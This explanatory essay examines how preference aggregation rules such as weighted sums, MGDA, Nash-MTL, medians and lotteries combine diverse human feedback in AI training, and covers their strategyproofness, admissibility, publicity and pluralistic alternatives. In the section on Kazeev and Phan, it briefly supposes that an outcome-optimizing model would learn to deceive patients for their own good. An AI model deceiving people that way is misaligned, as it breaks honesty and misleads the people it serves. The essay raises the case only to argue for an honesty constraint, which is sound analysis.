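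The worst case in Kleine Buening and colleagues is similar. One labeler pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but accompanies that labeler's favorite answer. This is enough to make a method that maximizes total welfare choose a nearly worthless answer, even if everyone else is honest.

They also prove that with k labelers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare. To prove this, they translate voting problems into training problems and use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

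One proposed compromise is to take the median of the labelers' estimated preferences, one feature at a time. If the developer can vary every feature independently, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. This condition may not hold in practice, because real features, such as length and thoroughness, often vary together.

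The median also ignores how strong people's preferences are. In the earlier example, where 70 people slightly preferred a blunt answer and 30 strongly preferred a cautious one, the median matches the preference of the 70. The proof that the method approaches the best total welfare requires the median to be close to the mean, and in that group it isn't.

Lotteries can also remove the incentive to lie. If the model answers each question as a randomly drawn person would, each person's report matters only when that person is drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF approaches such a strategyproof rule when labelers never err and the model samples its answers. If the model instead always gives the answer with the highest reward, it follows the Borda count, which people can manipulate.

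### Admissibility: preferences that deserve no protection

Suppose a third stakeholder, D, wants only to maximize A's loss, so D's loss is A's loss with the sign reversed. In an equally weighted sum, D's loss cancels A's, and training ends at B's ideal, where A's loss is 50. MGDA and Nash-MTL never leave the starting point, because no step helps both A and D. The sum limits a cruel minority to its share of the weight, while MGDA and Nash-MTL let a single cruel person block everyone else. Under any of these rules, the developer has to exclude D's objective before training.

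Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue against aligning AI to aggregated preferences. They propose that a model pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Different groups can still have different conventions and value tradeoffs within these constraints.

They make honesty a constraint because lies can be useful. Inflated confidence in a treatment may help patients stick to it, so a model that optimizes results would learn to deceive people for their own good. If honesty were one term in a sum, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Under the constraint, the model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It refuses when no helpful answer meets the constraints.

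This also differs from giving honesty its own gradient in MGDA. Once the model meets a constraint, training can focus on other aims, whereas MGDA would keep requiring equal gains for honesty long after the model was honest enough.

The weak point is deciding what the floor contains. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean predictable, impersonal rules, and they do not claim that every statute is just. They also admit that the strictness of the honesty standard is a compromise with what companies can deploy. The people whose preferences the floor excludes will probably reject it, so its authority can't depend on everyone agreeing.

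### Publicity: what the developer can explain

Fixed weights are easy to publish. Anyone can ask why A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, and a committee can change the numbers. The weights are informative only if the developer also publishes the units of the losses and the source of the data.

A method that recomputes its weights at every step may produce thousands of sets of weights that nobody chose. The developer can still publish the principle behind them, much as a government publishes a tax formula. MGDA's principle is roughly "everyone gains equally from this starting model", which is clear enough for people to dispute. Nash-MTL's product of gains takes longer to explain but is based on a known set of axioms. PCGrad specifies a procedure but no principle for the result. Uncertainty weighting's principle is clear but would be very hard to defend in public, because it gives more weight to whoever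 the model already serves well.

The developer should publish each stakeholder's loss before and after training along with the principle, since a run may not follow the principle stated for it. Sorensen and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks report every objective separately and combine them only through an explicit formula, so that others can propose a different one. Ordinary RLHF falls well short of this. Conitzer and colleagues call its way of combining diverse preferences "rather intransparent or flawed."

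Publishing a rule can make manipulation easier, because people who know the rule can work out which false report would benefit them. Conitzer and colleagues note that ignorance of the rule may reduce the incentive to misreport, but they compare relying on that ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. A lottery with published weights avoids this problem, since honesty remains the best strategy even for people who know how it works.

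### Alternatives to a single compromise

Each of the five rules produces a single model, and much of the work on pluralistic alignment questions whether that should be the goal. Conitzer and colleagues keep that goal but want social choice theory to guide each decision, including who gives feedback and how developers combine it. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before training.

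Social choice theory doesn't determine which voting rule to use. In one example with 23 voters and three alternatives, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and a method called ranked pairs each produce a different winner. The theory does show the consequences of each rule, such as how sensitive it is to duplicates.

Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of model that display disagreement instead of resolving it:

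| Kind of model | Behavior | Decision that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all reasonable answers | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Adopts a perspective on request | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population would | Which population to copy |

An Overton model can present weak positions as equal to strong ones, and a steerable model can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

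*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to give each group of people influence in proportion to its size. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent another, RLHF without a penalty for changing the original model always gives the majority's answer. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does too. NLHF, which is unrelated to Nash bargaining, seeks a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons.

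Kim and colleagues' main axiom requires the model to give each group's favorite answer with probability at least some fraction of the group's share of the population. Another caps what a group can achieve by misreporting its preferences, so that only a group that is the whole population can make its favorite certain. A random dictatorship satisfies both perfectly, but it requires knowing the group sizes, which can't be determined from pairwise comparisons alone, so they work with all group sizes consistent with the data. The axioms depend only on first choices, so a compromise that is everyone's second choice gets no credit.

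In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn a small set of reward functions and train a separate model on each, instead of training a single compromise model. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward functions with about 70 percent of the total weight should score it higher. Reducing the average squared error to ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε functions, however many annotators there are. Users could then choose a model, see answers from several, or get one at random.

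They keep the set small partly to avoid the echo chambers that fully personal models might create. They also prove that a developer can remove the reward functions that disagree most with the population and lose little accuracy. This helps against extreme views, but it can't replace a minimum moral standard, because where a cruel view is common, the outliers may be the decent minority.

Conitzer and colleagues compare building separate models to friends splitting up when they can't agree on a restaurant. The comparison is a strong argument against compromise when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. It doesn't help when a government needs one system for all its citizens, or when a model allocates kidneys among patients with competing claims. Models with different goals may also conflict with each other.

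A 2026 position paper, *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, proposes letting people adjust the tradeoffs while the model is in use, because retraining a large model for every set of preferences is infeasible. Like Kazeev and Phan, it separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that they may not. Adjustable tradeoffs work well when a reader chooses between detail and brevity, but when a decision affects many people, somebody still has to choose the setting, so this approach only postpones the choice of a welfare function.

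### Where each rule is easiest to defend

| Rule | Setting | What the developer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | One reader's tradeoffs, or frequent low-stakes decisions for many people | Comparable units and honest head counts |
| Uncertainty weighting | Several noisy measurements of one fact | That disagreement is error |
| MGDA | A few trusted partners with equal claims | Comparable gains and a fair starting model |
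| PCGrad | Several tasks with a single owner | That the final tradeoff suits the owner |
| Nash-MTL | Partners who could keep the current model | A real fallback and agreed bargaining powers |

Suppose two hospitals jointly fine-tune a model that both already use. If they can't agree, each keeps the current version, so it is reasonable to measure gains from that version. MGDA suits them if they measure errors in the same way and have agreed to share the improvement equally. If their losses are in different units, Nash-MTL is easier to defend. If one hospital treats nine times as many patients, they can agree on unequal bargaining powers before training.

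None of this applies to the patients, who didn't negotiate. If the model serves one group of patients badly, an agreement between the hospitals doesn't resolve that group's complaint. A weighted sum over patients, with a limit on how badly the model may serve any group, would address the complaint more directly.

A developer may lack the data to apply some of these rules. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that a single comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population indifferent between two answers from one split into two strongly opposed halves. A developer with only such data can't apply the egalitarian or Nash rule to people's preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough.

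These rules are hardest to defend when a divided population cannot avoid a single model, such as one a government uses to decide who receives a benefit. Separate models are impossible, a lottery over answers would treat similar applicants differently, and there is no special reason to use the existing model as the baseline. A published weighted sum with a floor for every group is probably the easiest rule to defend in this case, because people can challenge both the weights and the floor, though they also need a body with the power to change them.
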